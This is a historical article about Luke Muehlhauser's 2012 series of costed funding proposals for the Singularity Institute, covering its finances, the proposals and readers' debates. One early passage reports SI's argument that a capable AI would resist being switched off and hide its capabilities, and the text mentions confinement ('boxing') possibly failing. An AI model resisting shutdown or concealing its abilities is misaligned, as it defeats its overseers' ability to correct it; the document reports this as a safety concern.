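# "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction": Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 funding proposals for the Singularity Institute

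## The Singularity Institute in 2012 and what the post contains

*How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* is a short post that Luke Muehlhauser published on the community blog LessWrong on 1 June 2012. He was then executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence. The post is an index with links to nine others, which he published between 25 May and 6 June. Each describes something that SI could do with donors' money. "AI risk" in these posts means the danger that AI more capable than humans ends human civilization or permanently ruins it.

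In May, before the series came out, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, publicly advised against donating to SI.

### What SI believed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011). Its stated mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. In February 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, and many of its older web pages now carry the later name.

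Muehlhauser explained the argument behind the mission in an interview that MIRI (2011) published when he joined the staff. He argued that human intelligence is information processing in a brain, and that the brain is only the first platform evolution happened to produce, so a faster and more flexible one should do better. Machines had already passed humans at chess and many other single tasks. The strategic plan adds the step that worried SI most, which is that once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own designs, and the improved versions can do it again. SI called this an "intelligence explosion."

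Such a machine would pursue whatever goal its programmers had given it, even if it realized partway through that they had meant something else. Muehlhauser's example was an AI told to maximize pleasure. It might kill everyone by turning most of the Earth's resources into computers, then run as many tiny digital minds as possible through the most pleasurable experience there is, over and over. Switching it off might not work either, since a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that being switched off would defeat its goal and would hide how capable it was. Even if one team's system could be unplugged, other teams would be only months or years behind.

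SI's answer was "Friendly AI," a very capable AI whose goals are designed to be good for humanity, so that nobody has to hold it back by force. Muehlhauser said that most of the open problems were in mathematics and philosophy, which was why SI had produced no AI code and was looking mainly for mathematicians. Donations to SI therefore paid for people's time, papers and events, and outsiders could not easily tell whether any of that had made a catastrophe less likely.

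### Staff and money

In September 2011, SI had eight full-time staff, who cost $368,000 a year, or $46,000 each on average. Four were research fellows: Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and Muehlhauser. In notes on a February 2011 interview with SI staff, Karnofsky (2011) recorded salaries of around $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar, and $36,000 for Salamon. Some junior researchers got room and board plus $1,500 a month.

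According to the same notes, SI spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Karnofsky marked these figures as rough. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page show higher figures. SI took in $914,898 in 2010. In 2011 it took in $946,356 and spent $955,744. Contributions made up $664,211 of the 2011 income, and nearly all the rest was program revenue, a category that would include ticket sales for the Singularity Summit, SI's annual conference. SI ended 2011 with net assets of $430,443, enough for a little over five months at that year's rate of spending.

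The Singularity Institute's revenue for 2012 was $1,633,946, including $1,006,055 in contributions. So when Muehlhauser wrote the series, he was running an organization that operated on roughly a million dollars a year and had little in reserve.

Research was only part of the staff's work. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012) describes them preparing that year's Summit, building a new website, running a rationality camp and helping to spin off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organization meant to teach people to think more clearly. Muehlhauser and about a dozen collaborators were also working on research articles.

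### Muehlhauser's rise

Muehlhauser had come to SI barely a year before. He had studied psychology at university but thought of himself as self-taught, and he wrote a blog and hosted a podcast of interviews with philosophers and scientists. He was raised as an enthusiastic evangelical Christian but lost his faith after reading about the historical Jesus and about science. He then began studying reasoning because he did not want to be that wrong again.

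In April 2011 he moved to the Bay Area and became an unpaid visiting fellow, in effect an intern. He had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply, until Louie Helm, a former fellow, talked him into it over Skype. He spent more than a hundred hours on one of his first projects, SI's first strategic plan. SI hired him as a researcher on 1 September, the same day as Helm, who became director of development.

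Muehlhauser was running the institute by 10 December, when he posted *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Vassar was starting a personalized medicine company; he kept the title of president but gave up his salary. When asked whether it would look bad to have a recent intern in charge, Muehlhauser replied that SI was not somewhere you had to "pay your dues." He conceded that the change had left the research team with one fewer researcher. He also estimated that the thinking for 30 to 40 papers was already done, but SI lacked people to write them up. Several of the proposals he priced the following spring would pay for that kind of work.

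### LessWrong and its donors

LessWrong is a group blog about how to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. It grew out of hundreds of articles that Yudkowsky had written for another blog, Overcoming Bias, hoping to build a community that could think clearly about problems like Friendly AI. By August 2011 it had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, and local groups met in more than two dozen places. Muehlhauser had come to SI's attention there by quickly collecting over 10,000 points from other readers' votes.

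SI drew recruits and income from the site, and Muehlhauser called its community "an indispensable source of human and financial capital." A matching drive in the summer of 2011 raised $250,000. Nobody gave more than $25,000, and more than 40 people gave $1,000 or more. Muehlhauser credited perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money, which would be $50,000 or more if he meant the whole $250,000, to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky was writing to spread the same ideas.

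These donors also checked up on SI. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong member who had no affiliation with SI and had never donated to it looked into its finances and published the results. Muehlhauser was writing for readers like this member.

They were being asked to support a very small field. In the series, Muehlhauser counted about four AI risk researchers at SI, about four at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and none yet at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, though he thought it might soon have one or two. Even this count overstates SI's research staff, since its four consisted of about 40% of Shulman's time, a quarter of Muehlhauser's own, about 90% of Kaj Sotala's, and varying shares of other people's. Sotala was one of SI's remote researchers, part-time paid contractors who did literature searches, writing and editing. The three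 shares Muehlhauser quantified add up to about one and a half full-time people. He left Yudkowsky out of the count because Yudkowsky was busy helping to launch CFAR.

At Oxford, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong seemed to be working on AI risk more or less full time. Muehlhauser was unsure whether Anders Sandberg and Vincent Müller were too, and he expected their institute to return to other subjects once Bostrom had finished his book *Superintelligence*. So few people were working on AI risk that one more researcher would have been a noticeable addition.

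### How SI had asked for money before

SI's earlier appeals mostly described a cause and offered to double the donor's gift. In May 2007, it announced a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (Boing Boing, 2007) reported that the money was for a long-term program to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems."

SI had already put prices on its work before the 2012 series, in an appeal quite different from the others. In MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), donors could choose which grant proposal to help fund, and SI publicly committed to any project that was fully funded. The proposals came with budgets. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a post on a blog about reducing suffering, preserves one of them, for a conference paper on anthropics (reasoning about what follows from the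 fact that one exists to observe anything). SI's standard estimate for a conference paper was 1.25 person-months. It multiplied this by 1.5 because the topic was broad, giving about 1.9, and charged $2,400 for each month of a skilled researcher's time. The labor came to $4,560, and conference fees, flights and a motel added $1,400, for a total of $5,960.

Few donors earmarked their gifts. Most of the money went to the general fund, and earmarked gifts fully paid for only two papers. Several planned papers appeared very late, and an outside author hired for one never delivered. SI understandably went back to general appeals.

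The 2011 drives did not offer donors a similar list of priced projects. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* asked for help to fund "our research program" and to stage the Summit. In December Louie Helm, in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, listed the year's achievements and then, without prices, the plans for 2012: another Summit, a simpler website, a document setting out open research problems, more research associates, a paper on existential risk as a cause for philanthropists, and more varied sources of funding. The strategic plan had come a little closer to pricing its projects, with one list of activities for steady income and a longer one in case fundraising grew by $500,000. The longer list included two more full-time researchers, a summer program for mathematically gifted students and large prizes for solving important problems,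 but it did not divide the $500,000 among them.

Some readers of the December appeal noticed the gap. One pointed out that the Summit roughly paid for itself, so "my marginal dollar will not make or break the Summit." Another cited Karnofsky's February interview, in which SI staff had said they had no immediate plans for more funding. Helm objected that Jasen Murray, who had given most of the answers, ran a program for visiting students and knew nothing about the organization's finances. Karnofsky replied in the same thread that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and SI's chief operating officer had corrected the notes before publication. Helm thanked him and admitted having been "uninformed about all those details."

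Muehlhauser's own answer that month was still vague, though he was posting cost estimates six months later. When a reader asked what SI would do with $10 million or $100 million, he said it would hire more researchers and "figure out the best way to spend that money." His best guess was that SI would make its case in person to the world's leading mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, and pay those it convinced to work together in one building.

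### The index post

The post of 1 June is only a few lines long. Muehlhauser writes that he is producing a series on how to purchase AI risk reduction. He limits it to donations to SI, since other organizations "will have to speak for themselves about their plans." He says each post "outlines a concrete proposal, with cost estimates," and then gives the nine links. He also points to a thread by John Maxwell for brainstorming further ideas, and to *Facing the Singularity* as a quick primer on AI risk.

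In order of publication, the nine posts are these. Points are readers' votes for a post minus votes against it.

| Post | Date in 2012 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* | 25 May | 28 |
| *Funding Good Research* | 27 May | 38 |
| *Short Primers on Crucial Topics* | 31 May | 35 |
| *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* | 1 June | 33 |
| *Building the AI Risk Research Community* | 1 June | 26 |
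| *Reaching young math/compsci talent* | 2 June | 10 |
| *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* | 2 June | 21 |
| *Strategic research on AI risk* | 6 June | 13 |
| *Building toward a Friendly AI team* | 6 June | 39 |

"AGI" in one of the titles stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. "Strategic research" in another is the study of how AI might develop and which actions would help, as opposed to technical work on building safe AI. Four of the nine posts are dated after 1 June, so Muehlhauser must have added their links later.

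The index itself has about 22 points and five comments, three of them about a broken link. In the fourth, a reader called for large-scale government funding, steered by a political action committee. The fifth is a reply whose writer doubted that SI's management could absorb more than about twice its current budget. By comparison, SI's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, an answer to Karnofsky's criticism posted on 12 June, has 152 points.

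Muehlhauser mainly broadened the 2009 menu, which had budgets for papers and other small grants, by adding proposals for recruiting students, talking to AGI researchers and planning a future research team. Alongside the dollars, he often listed the hours or months of work needed from a named person, so readers could see when a project would also use up Yudkowsky's time. Each proposal had its own comment thread, where people could dispute it separately. According to SI's progress report, some of the projects were already under way and others could start if enough money came in. Unlike the 2009 appeal, the index post does not invite donors to choose a project, so gifts still went to SI as a whole.

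The title refers to purchasing risk reduction, but the post promises cost estimates, meaning the money and staff time an activity would take. To compare SI with another charity, a donor would also need to know its cost-effectiveness, which here means the reduction in the probability of catastrophe per dollar spent.

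## Four proposals to pay for writing: a wiki, academic papers, primers and a list of open problems

Muehlhauser's first four posts all proposed using donations to pay for writing. By his account, SI's researchers and their colleagues at Oxford had never written up most of their thinking about AI risk, even in blog posts. It was in their heads and their Google Docs, and anyone who wanted to learn it had to spend dozens of hours talking to them. In one comment, he wrote that when a gifted mathematician read Yudkowsky's articles and told SI that parts of the argument didn't make sense, the staff would agree and explain that the missing parts were among "the 55 pieces that have never been written up."

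### A scholarly wiki on AI risk

Muehlhauser's most expensive proposal of the four, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, was for an online encyclopedia modeled on Scholarpedia, a wiki that only selected experts can edit. SI's researchers would edit it at first, and remote researchers would do much of the writing, at about the level of *Scientific American*. Experts would comment on the articles instead of formally peer-reviewing them. He listed 111 articles, on subjects from decision theory to "AI boxing" (confining an AI so that it cannot affect the outside world).

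Muehlhauser wanted a wiki because readers have different objections. He argued that even a 65-page article by the philosopher David Chalmers could answer only a tiny fraction of the objections that seemed obvious to one reader or another. On a wiki, someone who already expected powerful AI soon could go straight to the reasons why confining an AI ("boxing") might fail, while someone who doubted the timing could start with the arguments about that.

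The wiki would cost $462,000 over two years, or about $4,200 per article. SI would pay remote researchers and writers $16,000 a month, or $384,000 in all. Its own staff would put in 1,920 hours, which Muehlhauser valued at $48,000 ($25 an hour), and the website would cost another $30,000. At SI's 2011 rate of spending, the wiki would have used roughly a quarter of the budget each year.

The post mistakenly gives the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months. A reader pointed out that 1,920 hours over 24 months is 80 hours a month. At 80 hours a week, the staff would have worked more than 8,000 hours, at a cost of over $200,000.

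Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, wanted SI to spend the money differently. Dai suggested writing down the unpublished ideas as concisely as possible, in posts or papers, and filling the gaps in LessWrong's existing wiki. Dai also wanted SI to push to make AI risk a proper academic discipline, perhaps by hosting a conference. Muehlhauser's series of posts, Dai had noticed, tended to cover the basics and stop "before actually getting to the good stuff," and Dai did not want SI to repeat this on a larger scale. Muehlhauser replied that SI was already working on all three suggestions.

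Other readers expected the wiki to end up abandoned, as most wikis do. One of them ran a private wiki at the Future of Humanity Institute that "hasn't been a great success," and doubted that enough people had the free time to sustain a public one. Muehlhauser thought that wiki had failed for lack of a budget. SI would build its own only if it could pay people to write it. This is a reasonable answer while the money lasts, but his budget stopped after 24 months, and articles that experts are supposed to revise continuously would still need revising after that.

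SI took Dai's cheaper suggestion. In November 2012, *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* announced that SI had "massively improved" the existing wiki in preparation for the bigger one, and thanked eleven people for their work. When a reader listed twelve more articles that the wiki should have, LessWrong member Alex Mennen wrote seven of them as a volunteer.

No one built the bigger wiki. Years later, a newcomer considering reviving the idea asked under the original post, "why was this never done?" Several later sites have done parts of what it was meant to do. Yudkowsky wrote many encyclopedia-style articles on AI safety for Arbital, a website for explanations that has since closed. AISafety.info, started by the YouTuber Rob Miles, has answers to newcomers' questions. The research group AI Impacts has a wiki with sections on when advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might improve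 and the arguments for AI risk.

### Papers by established philosophers

Kaj Sotala had commented that he couldn't judge the wiki without knowing what else the money could buy. Muehlhauser quoted him two days later and proposed an alternative, paying skilled academics to write papers that SI wanted but had no time to write. SI would choose the topic, approach a few suitable people with an offer, and comment on the drafts of whoever accepted.

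The institute had just done this for the first time, granting $20,000 to the philosopher Rachael Briggs (now R. A. Briggs) for an introductory paper on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had devised. Briggs was then a research fellow in Australia, according to Briggs's CV (2024). *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice picked a Briggs paper on decision theory as one of the year's ten best philosophy papers.

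Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory of rational choice, you compare what each possible act would cause. Under timeless decision theory, you choose as if you were determining the result of your reasoning wherever it happens, including in a copy of you or in the mind of someone predicting you.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives an example in which causal and timeless reasoners choose differently. Police arrest a woman and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets a year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Neither cares what happens to the other. A causal reasoner confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does, and so both serve five years. A timeless reasoner expects the clone to reason the same way and stays silent, so both serve one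 year. SI cared about this because it expected AIs to rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky argued that a causal reasoner that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems.

The grant required the paper to be published in one of ten philosophy journals that SI named. Some readers thought this unwise, since no author can guarantee that a paper will pass peer review, which can take years. One compared it with grants from the American Educational Research Association, which also offered up to $20,000 for a year's project but only required the recipient to write an article fit to submit.

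Others were surprised by the price. Muehlhauser said that the paper would take many months because Briggs had to condense 200 pages of material into 20 to 30, a suitable length for a journal. The price works out to between $670 and $1,000 a page. A reader who had recently written a paper for the US Department of Defense put its cost at $2,000 a page, though only about a quarter of that had gone to the writer.

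The main alternative commenters proposed was a prize. SI would announce a topic and pay for the best paper, which might attract philosophers, economists and computer scientists it would never have thought to approach. Someone objected that one very good researcher might do better than whoever was willing to work without guaranteed pay. The prize's advocate then suggested splitting the $20,000 into a $10,000 grant and a $10,000 prize and comparing the results, which seems a good way to settle it. SI did offer a much smaller prize that summer. MIRI's July newsletter (2012) advertised $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety at the AGI-12 conference.

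It is unclear whether Briggs ever finished the paper. By September, Alex Altair, a new research fellow at SI, was working on a paper about the same theory, according to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it had published Altair's paper and recommended it as a "handy introduction" for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. The announcement also pointed readers to Yudkowsky's longer paper and to an FAQ that Muehlhauser had co-written, but did not mention Briggs. MIRI had required Briggs to publish in a journal, but it put Altair's paper straight on its own website so that readers would not have to wait two years for a journal to publish it.

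The ideas reached a leading journal eight years after the grant, under another name. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a reworked version, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. A philosophy journal rejected the paper. Schwarz, one of the referees, thought it made a significant point but fell short on clarity, coherent argument and its account of the existing literature. The biggest gap in the theory was that the paper offered no method for working out what would follow if a mathematical function produced an output other than its actual one, which an agent must do to apply the theory.

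Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, which he treats as a separate matter. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers are less likely to target people who would refuse. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment right from neutral premises.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) got the theory into *The Journal of Philosophy*. Levinstein is an academic philosopher. In 2012, a commenter had guessed that the most valuable thing SI was buying from Briggs might be a name and an affiliation that a journal would accept. Schwarz's complaints suggest that an academic's knowledge of the literature mattered at least as much. On that evidence, SI was right to look for an academic, even if its $20,000 doesn't seem to have produced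 the paper.

### Short primers

Most people who could help would never read an academic paper, or the hundreds of articles that Yudkowsky had written. Muehlhauser proposed writing primers for them, each about ten pages long, on existential risk, AI risk, Friendly AI, optimal philanthropy and rationality. Each primer would require 80 hours of an author's time, $4,000 for remote researchers to track down statistics and references, and $1,000 for design and a Kindle version. One primer in English would cost $7,000 at the $25 an hour he had used for the wiki, and each translation would cost another $2,000.

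Muehlhauser had already spent about 60 hours on *Facing the Singularity*, an online introduction that he considered similar in length. Several people, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were already sending it to newcomers. The difficulty was finding authors. He named Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander (then writing as Yvain) and himself, but all three were busy.

One reader checked the translation price against a rate that a publisher's employee had once mentioned, about 8 euros per 1,000 words for good translators. Another reader put *Facing the Singularity* at about 14,000 words, so a translation at that rate would cost a little over 100 euros. Muehlhauser's figure included checks and improvements by several translators, but that hardly explains so large a difference.

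Readers worried more about distribution. Muehlhauser had suggested leaving printed copies around the top mathematics, computer science and philosophy departments, and one reader warned that SI might become known as a group that leaves books promoting its ideas lying around. Another doubted that someone like the mathematician Terence Tao would read a primer. When this reader had posted links to a personal website in discussions among people of that caliber, the links seldom got more than two clicks.

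*Facing the Singularity* was nearly done when Muehlhauser made the proposal, and he published its last chapters that summer, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The following April it became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), a pay-what-you-want ebook. The book's website credits volunteers or contractors by name for two translations, into French and German. SI does not appear to have produced the rest of the primers as a set.

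MIRI published longer books instead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collected an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short introduction to AI risk for general readers, was closer to what Muehlhauser had proposed. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) compiled Yudkowsky's old articles. In September 2025, the commercial publisher Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and is MIRI's best-known attempt to reach the public.

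### Open problems in Friendly AI

When Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, one of his first suggestions was that SI write down the problems it was trying to solve. People who became convinced that Friendly AI mattered would ask what the technical research agenda was, and SI had little to show them. His article *So You Want to Save the World* mapped broad categories of questions but did not set out the agenda. He raised the idea again in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*.

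Yudkowsky would spend a month writing a series of LessWrong posts on the problems. Muehlhauser would then organize a team of about ten people to turn the posts into an academic document over several months. He estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. He had first written 250 hours, but corrected the figure when a reader asked why he had given Yudkowsky's time in months and his own in hours.

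One of the listed problems was to find a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and combines their predictions. The standard version places the reasoner outside the world, much as Descartes separated mind from matter. The reasoner receives data and makes predictions, but nothing in the world can alter or destroy it. A real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world, and if it can't represent that fact, it may not understand that dropping an anvil on that hardware would stop it from thinking.

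Another problem was how to use realistic models of how people decide to infer what they want. An AI that took every choice at face value would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke. In a 2004 paper, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a person's true preferences. Muehlhauser thought neuroscience might improve on this by predicting when more automatic systems in the brain overrule choices people make by thinking ahead.

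Readers disagreed about whether some of the problems were open. One reader thought that updateless decision theory, a close relative of timeless decision theory, already dealt with the non-Cartesian problem well enough. Such disagreement is a reason to write the list, since people can dispute a problem only after somebody has stated it.

The list would still have been incomplete. Muehlhauser wrote that SI should keep much of its agenda secret, and compared it to the DNA of "a synthesized supervirus." He didn't explain why, but presumably some of the results would help people build a powerful AI even if they didn't know how to make it safe. LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* defines an open problem in Friendly AI as one that somebody must solve to build a Friendly AI but plausibly not to build a superintelligence with arbitrary goals. SI might have used a similar test to decide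 what to publish, since progress on such problems should mostly help people who are careful about safety. One reader wrote of the secrecy, "I'm uncomfortable with this." It also prevented donors from assessing the unpublished research.

Yudkowsky's month of writing was repeatedly delayed. The July newsletter announced the posts, and *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* told readers to expect them from late August. In late September a commenter asked where they were. Yudkowsky wrote up one of the listed topics, the economics of self-improving AI, in 2013. But that October, in a conversation with Karnofsky and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, he still said, "I need to describe a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI." He thought he might post a first draft on Facebook. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

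MIRI released an agenda by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares at the end of 2014, more than three and a half years after Muehlhauser first suggested one. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) covers six topics under three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. It includes versions of both problems described above. The section on reliable agents covers how an AI can model a world that contains it, and the attempt to infer human preferences appears as "value learning."

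Once MIRI had published an agenda and papers, outsiders could judge its work. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky went on to lead, had twelve reviewers read three recent MIRI papers. Eight of the reviewers were from outside Open Philanthropy, according to Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research." Two years later MIRI moved back toward secrecy, announcing that it would by default keep private most of what it found in its newer lines of research.

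## Five proposals to recruit, persuade and plan

Muehlhauser's other five proposals aimed to recruit people to work on AI risk, persuade AGI researchers to be careful, and work out what everyone should do. He had promised cost estimates, but the posts on AGI researchers, strategic research and a Friendly AI team contain none. The other two include estimates for only two new projects, a survey paper ($5,500) and a summer program (about $30,000).

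### A larger research community

Muehlhauser suggested that one way to purchase AI risk reduction was to have more people studying AI risk. Besides the wiki and the open problems document, he proposed more introductory articles, an annual conference and perhaps a journal. He was unsure about the journal because a good one is expensive to run and existing journals already accepted papers on AI risk. He also warned that the field might attract more people without producing useful work, "like so many academic disciplines."

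A reader objected that a separate journal or conference could cut AI risk researchers off from people in related fields. The reader thought that a field's own journal results from its growth rather than causing it. The reader then noticed that AGI researchers seemed to have built a community around their own conference, and wondered whether academics were more comfortable presenting to people who shared their interests.

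The Future of Humanity Institute was already organizing a conference in Oxford that December on the impacts of AGI, right after AGI-12, the annual meeting of AGI researchers. Muehlhauser wanted SI to help turn it into a series, but had no cost estimate yet. According to *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), the organizers accepted 11 of 39 submissions, and the vast majority of the roughly 150 people at AGI-12 also attended. So this separate conference did not isolate people who worried about AGI from people trying to create it. It does not seem to have become a series.

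Müller was not sure the new field was respectable yet. He wrote that its efforts risked looking "more like theological speculation than like science," because nobody knew what form a general AI would take. He also thought academics had largely discredited the word "singularity," which only one submission had used in its title. SI had dropped the word from its own name by the time he wrote this.

The survey, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk," was meant to summarize the problem and classify every proposed response. It was already under way when Muehlhauser listed it. He estimated that it would take $5,000 for Sotala's time, $500 for other remote researchers and 30 hours of his own time.

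Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers that November for comments on *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. In July 2013 MIRI released the report as *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), which no longer listed Muehlhauser as an author. It had 82 pages and more than 250 references, and covered what society might do (ignore the risk, regulate AGI or ban it), how people might constrain an AGI from outside, and how they might design one to be safe. Sotala, who did most of the work, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field.

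Muehlhauser had said the survey was intended for a journal, but journal publication took much longer. *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, received it in April 2014 and published it that December as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. If the 2012 estimate held, SI paid about $67 a page for the report, not counting Muehlhauser's time, while it had offered Briggs at least $670 a page. The report looks like one of the best bargains in the series, even though a survey is easier to write than an original philosophy paper.

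### Young mathematicians

SI expected Friendly AI to require new mathematics. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser argued for recruiting mathematicians and computer scientists while they were young. He said young people were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, not yet entrenched in careers and status games, and better at inventing new mathematics because the mind declines with age.

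Readers disputed the third reason. One asked whether SI would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, if he called wanting to work on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied, "No, obviously not." Another reader cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which put mathematicians' peak productivity in their late 20s or early 30s. Their output later fell to less than a quarter of the peak, though the average quality of their contributions stayed about the same.

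The reader who cited Simonton then remembered writing an earlier post that cited studies finding middle-aged scientists the most productive. Someone else pointed out that the earlier post relied mostly on data from after the 1960s, while many of Simonton's sources dated from the 1960s or earlier. Nobody settled the matter, but SI's plan didn't depend on it, because students with no career to give up are easier to recruit regardless of how productive mathematicians are after 35.

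Muehlhauser's favorite recruiting tool was Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he said a surprising proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read. He planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments. SI would also send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press. With more money, it could sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and arrange a series of conversations so that an interested student always had a "next person" to talk to. Muehlhauser listed the cost of all of these as "cost estimate in progress."

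One reader thought unsolicited books would look like spam and make SI seem like cranks. Another replied that Oxford University Press was a respectable publisher, and that they personally would look at the first couple of pages of any book that came in the mail, even the Book of Mormon.

The idea of giving out books came back in 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with risks to humanity's future, granted $28,000 to give copies of the Harry Potter story to winners of mathematical olympiads. A defender of the grant argued that olympiad winners were a good choice partly because any who were inspired by the book could go on to SPARC, the summer program that Muehlhauser had priced at $30,000.

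SPARC was a free program on rationality for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. Muehlhauser said that it would not have classes on existential risk, but expected it to interest talented students in "efficient altruism." A reader doubted that it would do better than established mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS, which had very good teachers and much more money, and suggested that SI could wait and recruit the camps' students when they were a little older. SI answered that these camps didn't teach the same things and "don't put these young students into contact with us."

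SPARC became one of the longest-lived projects in the series. By 2015 it cost about $90,000 a year, three times the original estimate, even though nearly all its instructors were volunteers. Open Philanthropy granted it $304,000 in 2016 and renewed the grant with $560,000 in 2018. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) records another $700,000, and Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) records a final "exit grant" of $180,000. The four grants total about $1.74 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $340,000 to a European camp partly modeled on SPARC, according to its *Center for Applied Rationality*.

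Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it could not easily assess what SPARC had achieved, because the program was young and its students were still in high school. It was impressed by the students' talent and by the instructors, who included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two graduate students working on computer science and AI. This is good evidence that SPARC attracted the people SI wanted, but much weaker evidence that attending changed what they did afterward, since students this able would probably have done well anyway.

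In 2026 SPARC asked for funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. It had run every year since 2012 and now took about 30 students at a cost of $100,000 to $150,000. Quantitative trading firms were providing $120,000, and the organizers didn't want to depend on them alone. The program now has classes on AI safety, the kind of material Muehlhauser had said it would leave out.

### Persuading AGI researchers

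SI was unlikely to build the first AGI, so it also wanted to influence the people who might. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, Muehlhauser proposed talking to competent researchers whose work was relevant to AGI. He named Josh Tenenbaum, who studied how people learn and reason; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, who was trying to simulate a brain.

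To learn how to persuade them, SI was studying scientists who had abandoned dangerous research or become activists because of it. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before the war ended. Paul Berg joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of inserting genes from one organism into another. Michael Michaud resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he thought trying to contact aliens might be unsafe.

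One reader thought SI could do the most harm with this proposal. If its staff looked like cranks without realizing it, AGI researchers would associate concern about safety with "crankery." The reader's example was Yudkowsky's case for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Yudkowsky preferred it because it was simpler than theories in which only one outcome happens. But the reader argued that a theory has to predict what you will see, so many-worlds also needs a rule for picking out your branch, and that rule might add back all the complexity the theory had removed.

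Others replied that the rival theories also need extra information, to specify which random outcome occurred, and that LessWrong had already discussed the problem. The reader, who didn't much care whether many-worlds was true, argued that an expert who caught SI arguing carelessly about physics would expect its arguments about AI to be careless too, even if AI really was dangerous. That seems right, and it would have applied to anything SI sent a researcher like Legg. Another commenter suggested first asking the few AI researchers who were already sympathetic how to approach the rest.

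*A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* (Sotala, 2013) appears to be the finished study, and draws on research by Vincent Fagot. It covers people from Leonardo da Vinci, who kept his submarine designs secret, to the programmer Bill Joy, who wrote a famous warning about AI and other new technologies. It includes Rotblat and Berg but not Michaud. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he asked to leave in 1944 when it became clear that Germany would not build one. Berg was preparing to put the genome of a virus with tentative links to cancer into *E. coli* when another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about it and helped convince him to stop.

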